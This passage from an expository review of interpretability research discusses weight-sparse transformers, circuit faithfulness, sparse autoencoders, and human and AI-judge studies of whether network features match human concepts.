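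Allowing two or three times as many active numbers often led to many more confusions between types. This is the most direct evidence here that extreme sparsity can make units clearer, because the study compared them with the true latent variables. However, the method relies on the variables being few and local. When Gupta and colleagues tried it on RNA splicing, a biological problem that doesn't meet their assumptions, it did better than chance but couldn't identify the variables precisely.

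The sparse networks also made more errors on the tasks. Removing the limit and retraining only the second half of the network recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the first half had already extracted the information needed. The limit seems to reduce accuracy by forcing a yes-or-no decision at each position.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mainly restricted the connections between neurons rather than their activity. They trained small transformers on Python code with the usual objective of predicting the next token. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices started dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed usually fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000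 was nonzero. They also mildly limited activity, allowing at most a quarter of the values at each point to be nonzero.

Sparse weights make it harder to spread a concept over many neurons, because every extra neuron needs some of the few available connections. They also give meaning to the coordinates of the residual stream, usually called channels, because almost any rotation of the stream would turn zero weights into nonzero ones. Activity in the residual stream became sparser as the weights did.

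To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They used training to choose which nodes to keep, and froze the others at their average activations. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. They measured a circuit's size mainly by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes.

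At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But part of the 16-fold difference could come from measuring size by counting edges. If 100 neurons read from 100 channels, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them, while a model with 1% of its weights nonzero has about 100.

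### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which makes the matching mark more likely. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them.

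In a harder task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Because the first head computes an average, extra tokens should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the full model did. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

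This second circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the model. Its six channels have 283 connections to other parts, and some simplifications left out another 1,217. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Only some nodes in the string circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data. Gao and colleagues have good evidence for smaller circuits, but their evidence for clearer units comes from three circuits that they chose for their apparent simplicity and inspected by hand.

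### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and counted nodes instead of edges. On two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So sparse weights seem to shrink circuits, even without the advantage that counting edges gives sparse models.

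Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected how the full model worked. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, where the model would normally predict "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a faithful method shouldn't find a good circuit for something the model doesn't do.

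Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matched the first name's gender. In the examples used for pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also worked. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits almost always failed, so they must have been choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

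Pruning can go wrong in this way because removing nodes changes the computation. If two nodes have opposite effects, removing both can go unnoticed. A commenter on the post, who works on splitting models' weights into components, suggests removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that opposite effects can't reliably cancel out. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to sparse training.

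The criticism applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages in Drori's models usually produced much larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The 2026 study *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* trains models at several levels of sparsity to measure how the level affects conclusions about circuits.

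### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one nonzero weight from an MLP block and found where in ordinary text the transformer's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "on verbs of speaking".

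To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the tokens, since otherwise a rule that always applied would pass. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules held up reliably over ten samples of new text.

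| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training data. It supports the claim that individual weights are easier to interpret in sparse models, because these rules have to hold across all the text, not just on one task. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Single weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects, which makes their roles harder to measure, although the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size.

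### Why theory offers little help

Sparse recovery theorems guarantee that simple methods find the right answer to certain linear problems. *Rapture of the Deep* (Gribonval, Riccietti and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to these guarantees when the sparse object is a deep network's weights. It reports that an L1 penalty doesn't always make the weights sparse, and that rescaling between layers plays an important role in this.

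If the penalty covers only a layer's outgoing weights, training can reduce it by shrinking those weights and increasing the incoming ones to compensate, without making any weight zero. Similar rescaling could lower an SAE's sparsity penalty if its decoder directions had no fixed length.

Penalizing both layers closes this loophole but can create a trap. Suppose a single number u has to match a target of 1, with the loss (u − 1)² + 0.1|u|. The only minimum is at u = 0.95, and gradient descent can find it from any starting point. If we replace u with aw, the product of an outgoing and an incoming weight, and penalize both, the loss becomes

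(aw − 1)² + 0.1(|a| + |w|).

The best solution has a and w near 0.97 and a loss of about 0.2. But a = w = 0, with a loss of 1, is now also a local minimum, because any small change adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. Training that starts too close to zero will end at zero.

Knowing which weights should be nonzero may not make it easy to find their values either. In a linear problem this is a simple least-squares fit, but Gribonval and colleagues report that it can be NP-hard in a deep network, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Keeping the largest weights, as the OpenAI team did, is therefore a practical rule that isn't guaranteed to find the best sparse network. The polysemantic nodes that remain in their models could be due to imperfect training, or they could be useful to the models.

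### The price in computation

According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an H100, a common AI chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

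Gribonval and colleagues recommend structured sparsity, in which the nonzero weights follow a regular pattern that the hardware can use. The OpenAI team tried one such pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, and got a speedup of less than twofold. A regular pattern also restricts which connections a network can learn, so its circuits might be less clear than if the nonzero weights could go anywhere.

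At a fixed size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, still considers it a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A less drastic option is to make only a network's final layer sparse, which leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

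### From sparse models back to dense ones

Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to reach the abilities of the best dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. Training required that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with almost the same predictions.

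To test the bridges, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They switched its value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that tracked whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary and come from four-layer models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits a trained dense model's weights into sparse factors.

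A sparse model can imitate a dense one without working the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same ordered list. Bridges reduce this risk by requiring the two models to agree at many intermediate points, not just in their final predictions. But the sparse model could still compute the same result by a different method between one bridge and the next.

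## Do the sparse parts match human concepts?

Even if only one sparse code fits a network's activations, its parts may not match human concepts, because the recovery theorems apply to whatever latent variables lie behind the data. For example, one model of camera might leave a faint compression pattern in its photographs. Because the pattern is rare and unrelated to what the picture shows, a network could represent it along a single clean direction. But someone looking at the photographs that activate this feature would probably not see what they have in common.

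Researchers usually design SAEs to have many more entries than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions and few active entries per input. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that nothing in theory guarantees that a dictionary with these properties consists of human concepts. They trained three SAE designs on three image networks and three datasets. An AI model then described a sample of the entries and used each description to predict where the entry would be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

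| SAE design | Share of entries active | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50% | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time | 0.8% | 0.35 |

The sparsest design scored best, but the densest came second, so a sparser code isn't always easier to describe. The designs also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

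### From sparsity to concepts

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, acknowledged in 2024 that researchers had no formal justification for expecting sparsity to produce parts that can be described in a few words. Sharkey wrote that the case for sparsity was that it appeared to work, plus a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features. Researchers have since tried to make the case more precise.

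One argument is that sparse coding can recover the world's underlying causes, or latent variables, from a network's activations because only a few of these causes are active at once. To connect these variables to human concepts, Klindt and colleagues explicitly assume that a true latent variable is easier to interpret than a mixture of several. For example, a neuron that responds to elephants is easier to understand than one that responds to both elephants and balls. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) provides some support for the related idea that interpretable features are active in smaller regions of the space of images.

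But the assumption doesn't hold for every mixture. A neuron that adds up blankets, food and grass responds most strongly to picnics, and "picnic" is no harder to understand than "blanket". What people see as belonging together also depends on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple", "orange" and "android". The odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit, but "orange" if it is operating systems.

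Another argument for a match is that people and networks learn from the same world, so if both recover its latent variables, they should end up with the same concepts. Klindt and colleagues cite evidence that sparse codes from different networks converge on similar concepts, but those networks may agree because they have similar training data and objectives. People don't learn by predicting the next token of text in dozens of human and programming languages, and where they need different distinctions from a network that does, we should expect their concepts to differ.

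The third argument is about short descriptions, and it gives a reason to prefer parts that are neither too small nor too large. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to someone who already has the dictionary. Each active entry needs a label and a value, so the message for one token takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

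where D is the number of entries in the dictionary and B is the number of bits per value. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation vector itself takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 would then be 1, the lowest possible, but the label alone would take about 1,999 bits and the full message 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The sparsest code is worse than the ordinary SAE by this measure. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

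Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had entries like small dots. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their entries looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. People also find it natural to describe digits by their strokes.

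Description length also gives a rule for when a combination should have its own entry. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have two entries, one for each feature, or three, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The paper's formula adds up the entropy of each entry, and the table applies it to two cases.

| Inputs with both features | Two entries | Three entries |
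|---|---|---|
| 1% | L0 = 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 = 0.19, 0.954 bits |
| 8% | L0 = 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 = 0.12, 0.685 bits |

The three-entry dictionary is sparser in both cases, but it gives a shorter description only when A and B usually occur together. Human vocabulary seems to follow a similar rule. English has the word "picnic" for the combination of blanket, food and grass because that combination comes up often.

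A short description can still be unreadable. A compressed computer file, for example, looks like gibberish. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that a person can understand each entry without knowing which others are active. This requirement is sensible, but it comes from what people need and doesn't follow from shortness.

### What counts as a match

To test whether a feature matches a concept, we need to define both in the same terms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. The concept "dog" is the set of all inputs that show a dog, and a feature corresponds to the set of inputs that activate it. This fits existing practice, since researchers usually label a feature by looking at examples that activate it.

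Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of match between a feature and a concept. Detection requires the feature to be active on every example of the concept, but it may be active on other things too. Separation also requires it to be inactive on everything else in the data. Approximation requires the feature and the concept to match, within a small error, over the whole activation space, including regions with no data. The difference between separation and approximation matters when a dataset has gaps. If dogs are the only furry animals in a set of photographs, a feature for fur separates dogs perfectly, but it will also be active on photographs of cats outside that set.

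Features rarely match a human concept perfectly, so researchers measure how close the match is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a dog, and a feature is active on 120 photographs, 90 of which show a dog.

- Precision is the share of the feature's activations that are correct: 90/120 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the dogs that it finds: 90/100 = 0.90.
- The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.

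We need both precision and recall. A feature that is active on every photograph has a recall of 1 for dogs, but its precision is only 0.10 and its F1 score 0.18, because it is also active on cats, cars and everything else. If we look only at a feature's strongest activations, we can see high precision and miss low recall. A feature that has lost some of its examples to absorption, for instance, can still look perfect this way.

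Several features together may match a concept better than any one of them does. Suppose a second feature is active on 85 of the 90 dogs that the first found, but on only 5 of the first's 30 mistakes. If we count a photograph only when both features are active, precision rises to 85/90 = 0.94 and recall falls to 0.85, for an F1 score of 0.89. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU entries can separate a concept in this way only if no input outside the concept lies between the concept's examples in activation space. For example, the group cannot separate a concept whose examples form a ring around some other input.

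The 15 concepts tested were ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for reviews. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 matched a combination of entries better than any single entry. For the tench, a kind of fish, combining five entries raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768. But when the comparison included top-k SAEs as well, a single top-k entry was the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts. Whether a concept seems to have its own feature therefore depends partly on the SAE, even for the same network.

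### Tests with people

Tests of whether people understand sparse parts are older than SAEs on language models. In the word intrusion task, a person sees a list such as "one, two, three, elephant" and must find the word that doesn't belong. The other words all score highly on the same part of a representation, so the task is easy if that part has a clear meaning. According to Klindt and colleagues, people in a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues had a precision of 46% with dense word vectors and 92% with sparse ones. A 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues found a smaller improvement, from 57% to 71%.

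Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether sparsity helps people predict what a model will do. They replaced the final layer of an image classifier, which could use 2,048 features for each class, with a sparse layer that used about 20 to 30. This lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. They then showed people recruited online five features chosen at random from those the sparse layer used for an unnamed class. People had to choose which of three photographs the model matched most closely to that class.

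Participants chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where chance was 33.3%. But both layers use the same features, and five features make up much more of the evidence when a class uses 25 than when it uses 2,048. The dense layer might have scored near chance even if all its features had been perfectly clear. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people can follow a decision based on few features than that those features match human concepts.

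The sparse layers were useful in any case. Wong and colleagues examined a filter for toxic comments that its developers had retrained to stop treating the names of religious and other groups as signs of toxicity. Using a sparse final layer, they found that the filter now treated these names as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to some toxic comments got them past the filter.

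*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intrusion task to 56 dictionary features from a small language model. Each question had four texts that activated the feature and one that didn't. Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves and found the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the four texts activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They knew a lot about such features, so other people might do worse.

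Fewer studies have compared features with neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, rated the interpretability of 100 random dictionary features and 100 random MLP neurons, and the features scored significantly higher. This comparison predates recent work on describing neurons by their effects.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored each feature in image networks by how similar the images that activate it are. They asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more consistent. People agreed with the score 79% of the time, ranging from 56% when the two sets had similar scores to 94% when the scores were far apart. Dictionary features scored far higher than what the paper calls the original neurons. But those "neurons" were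 mostly coordinates of the residual stream, which there is little reason to expect to be meaningful, so we can learn little about MLP neurons from the comparison.

The largest recent study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), first found a flaw in an earlier test. In that test, people saw some images that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with middling ones that carried almost no information about the feature. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the feature was not. When scores were measured from these baselines, the two networks swapped places in the earlier study's ranking.

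In one test, people study a feature and then either click on the part of a new photograph where they expect it to be active or describe it in their own words, so they can't succeed by ruling out a wrong option. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people, on dictionary features from six image transformers. Clicks scored 86 for the larger of two models trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four models trained in other ways, where chance is 50. This suggests that people can partly understand the typical feature in all six models.

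All six models learned from photographs, so training on the same kind of data doesn't by itself make models' features equally clear to people. Better performance on other tasks didn't predict clearer features either. Models had clearer features when those features were active in small areas of the image, and when the models grouped images into broad categories as people do. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately.

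All these tests also depend on how researchers present or describe a feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a human study to compare five methods for describing neurons in image networks. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, did best by a clear margin, so labels with a single concept probably leave out part of what many neurons respond to.

### Where AI judges and people differ

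Human studies are expensive, so most interpretability scores come from AI models, which usually rank features much as people do. In the intrusion task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.85 with people's scores. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a formal test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. The judge passed when compared with three graduate students on 100 features.

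The absolute scores are less reliable. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly scored higher than the AI. Chiaburu and colleagues found the reverse on two features in an image network. The AI scored 0.66 on a feature for branches and 0.88 on one for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63 respectively. Most people recognised both concepts but had more trouble predicting how active the feature would be in each part of an image. Across 14 images, the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

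Raters can also agree on most individual answers and still disagree about features. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's predictions matched those of three people 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their feature scores was only 0.74. When nearly all the answers agree, a few differences are enough to change the order of the features.

The clearest warning about AI judges comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where an AI judge and a panel of three psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features. The psychologists accepted 138 and the AI accepted 286, with 103 in common. The paper emphasises the AI's recall, which was 75% (103/138), but its precision was 36% (103/286), so the psychologists rejected almost two-thirds of the features it accepted. An estimate of the share of interpretable features in a dictionary could be wrong by a factor of two if it relied on a judge like this one.

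### Sparse interactions between inputs

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, look for concepts without examining neurons or activation vectors. They hide parts of an input and record how the output changes, much like the film review whose ten words have 1,024 subsets. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of words S, which comes from game theory, is the part of the output that appears only when all the words in S are present:

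w(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

Here v(T) is the network's output when only the words in T are visible, and |S| is the number of words in S.

Suppose a network that scores reviews outputs 0 for "not", 2 for "good", −1 for "not good" and 0 when every word is hidden. The interaction between the two words is

v(both) − v("not") − v("good") + v(neither) = −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3.

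"Good" contributes 2 and the combination contributes −3, which add up to the output of −1. The interaction depends on the output for the empty input, and would be −2 if that output were 1.

The interactions within a set of words always add up to the network's output for that set, but this is true of any function, even a random one, so it isn't evidence of concepts. In networks, most interactions are also close to zero. Ren and colleagues tested networks that classify sentences, images and rows of tables, and for most of them 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output on every masked version of an input. In one of their examples, "take it easy", the three words together mean "calm down" and have an effect that none of them has alone.

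Calling these interactions concepts may be premature. The results depend on the values that replace hidden words or pixels, and Ren and colleagues adjusted these values slightly to make the interactions sparser. A concept should also apply to many inputs, but interactions differ between inputs. A set of pixels that forms a cat's head in one photograph may mean nothing in the next. However, the group reports that later work found strong interactions shared between inputs.

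Two networks trained on the same task can also have quite different interactions. Ren and colleagues compared pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the interactions are identical. After ordinary training on tabular data, the pairs scored between 0.25 and 0.40. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.63. If most interactions reflected concepts that the data require, we would expect closer agreement after ordinary training.

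The choice of basis matters here too. A Harsanyi interaction describes an AND, in which all the words must be present, so a concept that works like an OR takes many interactions to describe. If a network outputs 1 whenever a review contains at least one of ten words of praise, all 1,023 nonempty subsets of those words have a nonzero interaction, although a person could state the rule in one sentence. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an input with 20 parts has about a million masked versions.

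### Selective neurons in the human brain

A match between networks' sparse parts and human concepts would be more plausible if people's brains also represented concepts with sparse parts. The best-known evidence comes from the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, which lets researchers record single neurons while the patient is awake. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga et al., 2005) describes a neuron that responded to many different photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other people. Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

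A face and a written name look nothing alike, so the second neuron must respond to something more abstract than a visual pattern. But researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, and a neuron that responds to one of them may also respond to many things that weren't shown. Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such a neuron responds to roughly half a percent of things. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them, so the code is sparse but does not have a single concept per neuron.

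*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used dictionary features from language models to predict brain-scan responses to sentences in eight people. The scans measure voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. In one group of 160 voxels, which the study calls abstract, the method selected the same feature for 156. Features related to people predicted the responses of another group of voxels.

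Consistency across eight people suggests that such features track something the brain also tracks, but it doesn't show that the brain has the same parts. In the 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, sparse and dense word vectors predicted brain scans about equally well, although people found the sparse ones far easier to interpret. Information about people can predict a voxel's activity whether a model stores it in one feature or spreads it over hundreds of coordinates. Recordings from single neurons could better test whether the brain has the same parts, but Zhou and Klindt's comparison with macaque neurons found no significant relation.

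### Concepts that people lack

If any set of inputs can be a concept, then a feature that looks polysemantic may represent a single concept that people have no word for. Cammarata's neuron for sharp V shapes is one possible example. Zhang and colleagues cite Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), who argue more generally that machines have concepts that human vocabulary doesn't cover.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens. For each letter of the alphabet, they found the most selective entry that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these entries closely matched the letter. The entry for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", where the b comes later. It seems to represent something like "a b near the start", which is easy to understand but not a category that people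 normally use. A written rule for this entry scored 0.93 on new tokens of the kind used to write it, but its F1 score over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55, so a test on a narrow set of examples could easily have missed the poor fit.

They also examined pairs of entries that were active together. One entry responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, and both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". A programmer would recognise these as ways of editing a list, though no single English word covers exactly that set. Short rules described 31% of such combinations well. Others seemed meaningless, even when the two entries were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

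People may be able to recognize a concept they can't name. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell which new texts activate it, even if that person can't say why. By this standard, a test that requires a written description is too strict. Colin and colleagues measured both abilities and found that models whose features were easier to locate also had features that were easier to describe. Individual features could still be easy to locate and hard to describe, or the reverse.

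These tests cannot distinguish a concept that people could not grasp from a feature that is just noise, because both would fail every test. Stability and ablation tests could help, since they need no human judges. Researchers could also give people more time. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues spent 10 to 13 minutes on their session, while radiologists take years to learn to see patterns in scans that other people miss. Some of the features that failed these tests may be concepts that people could learn with practice.
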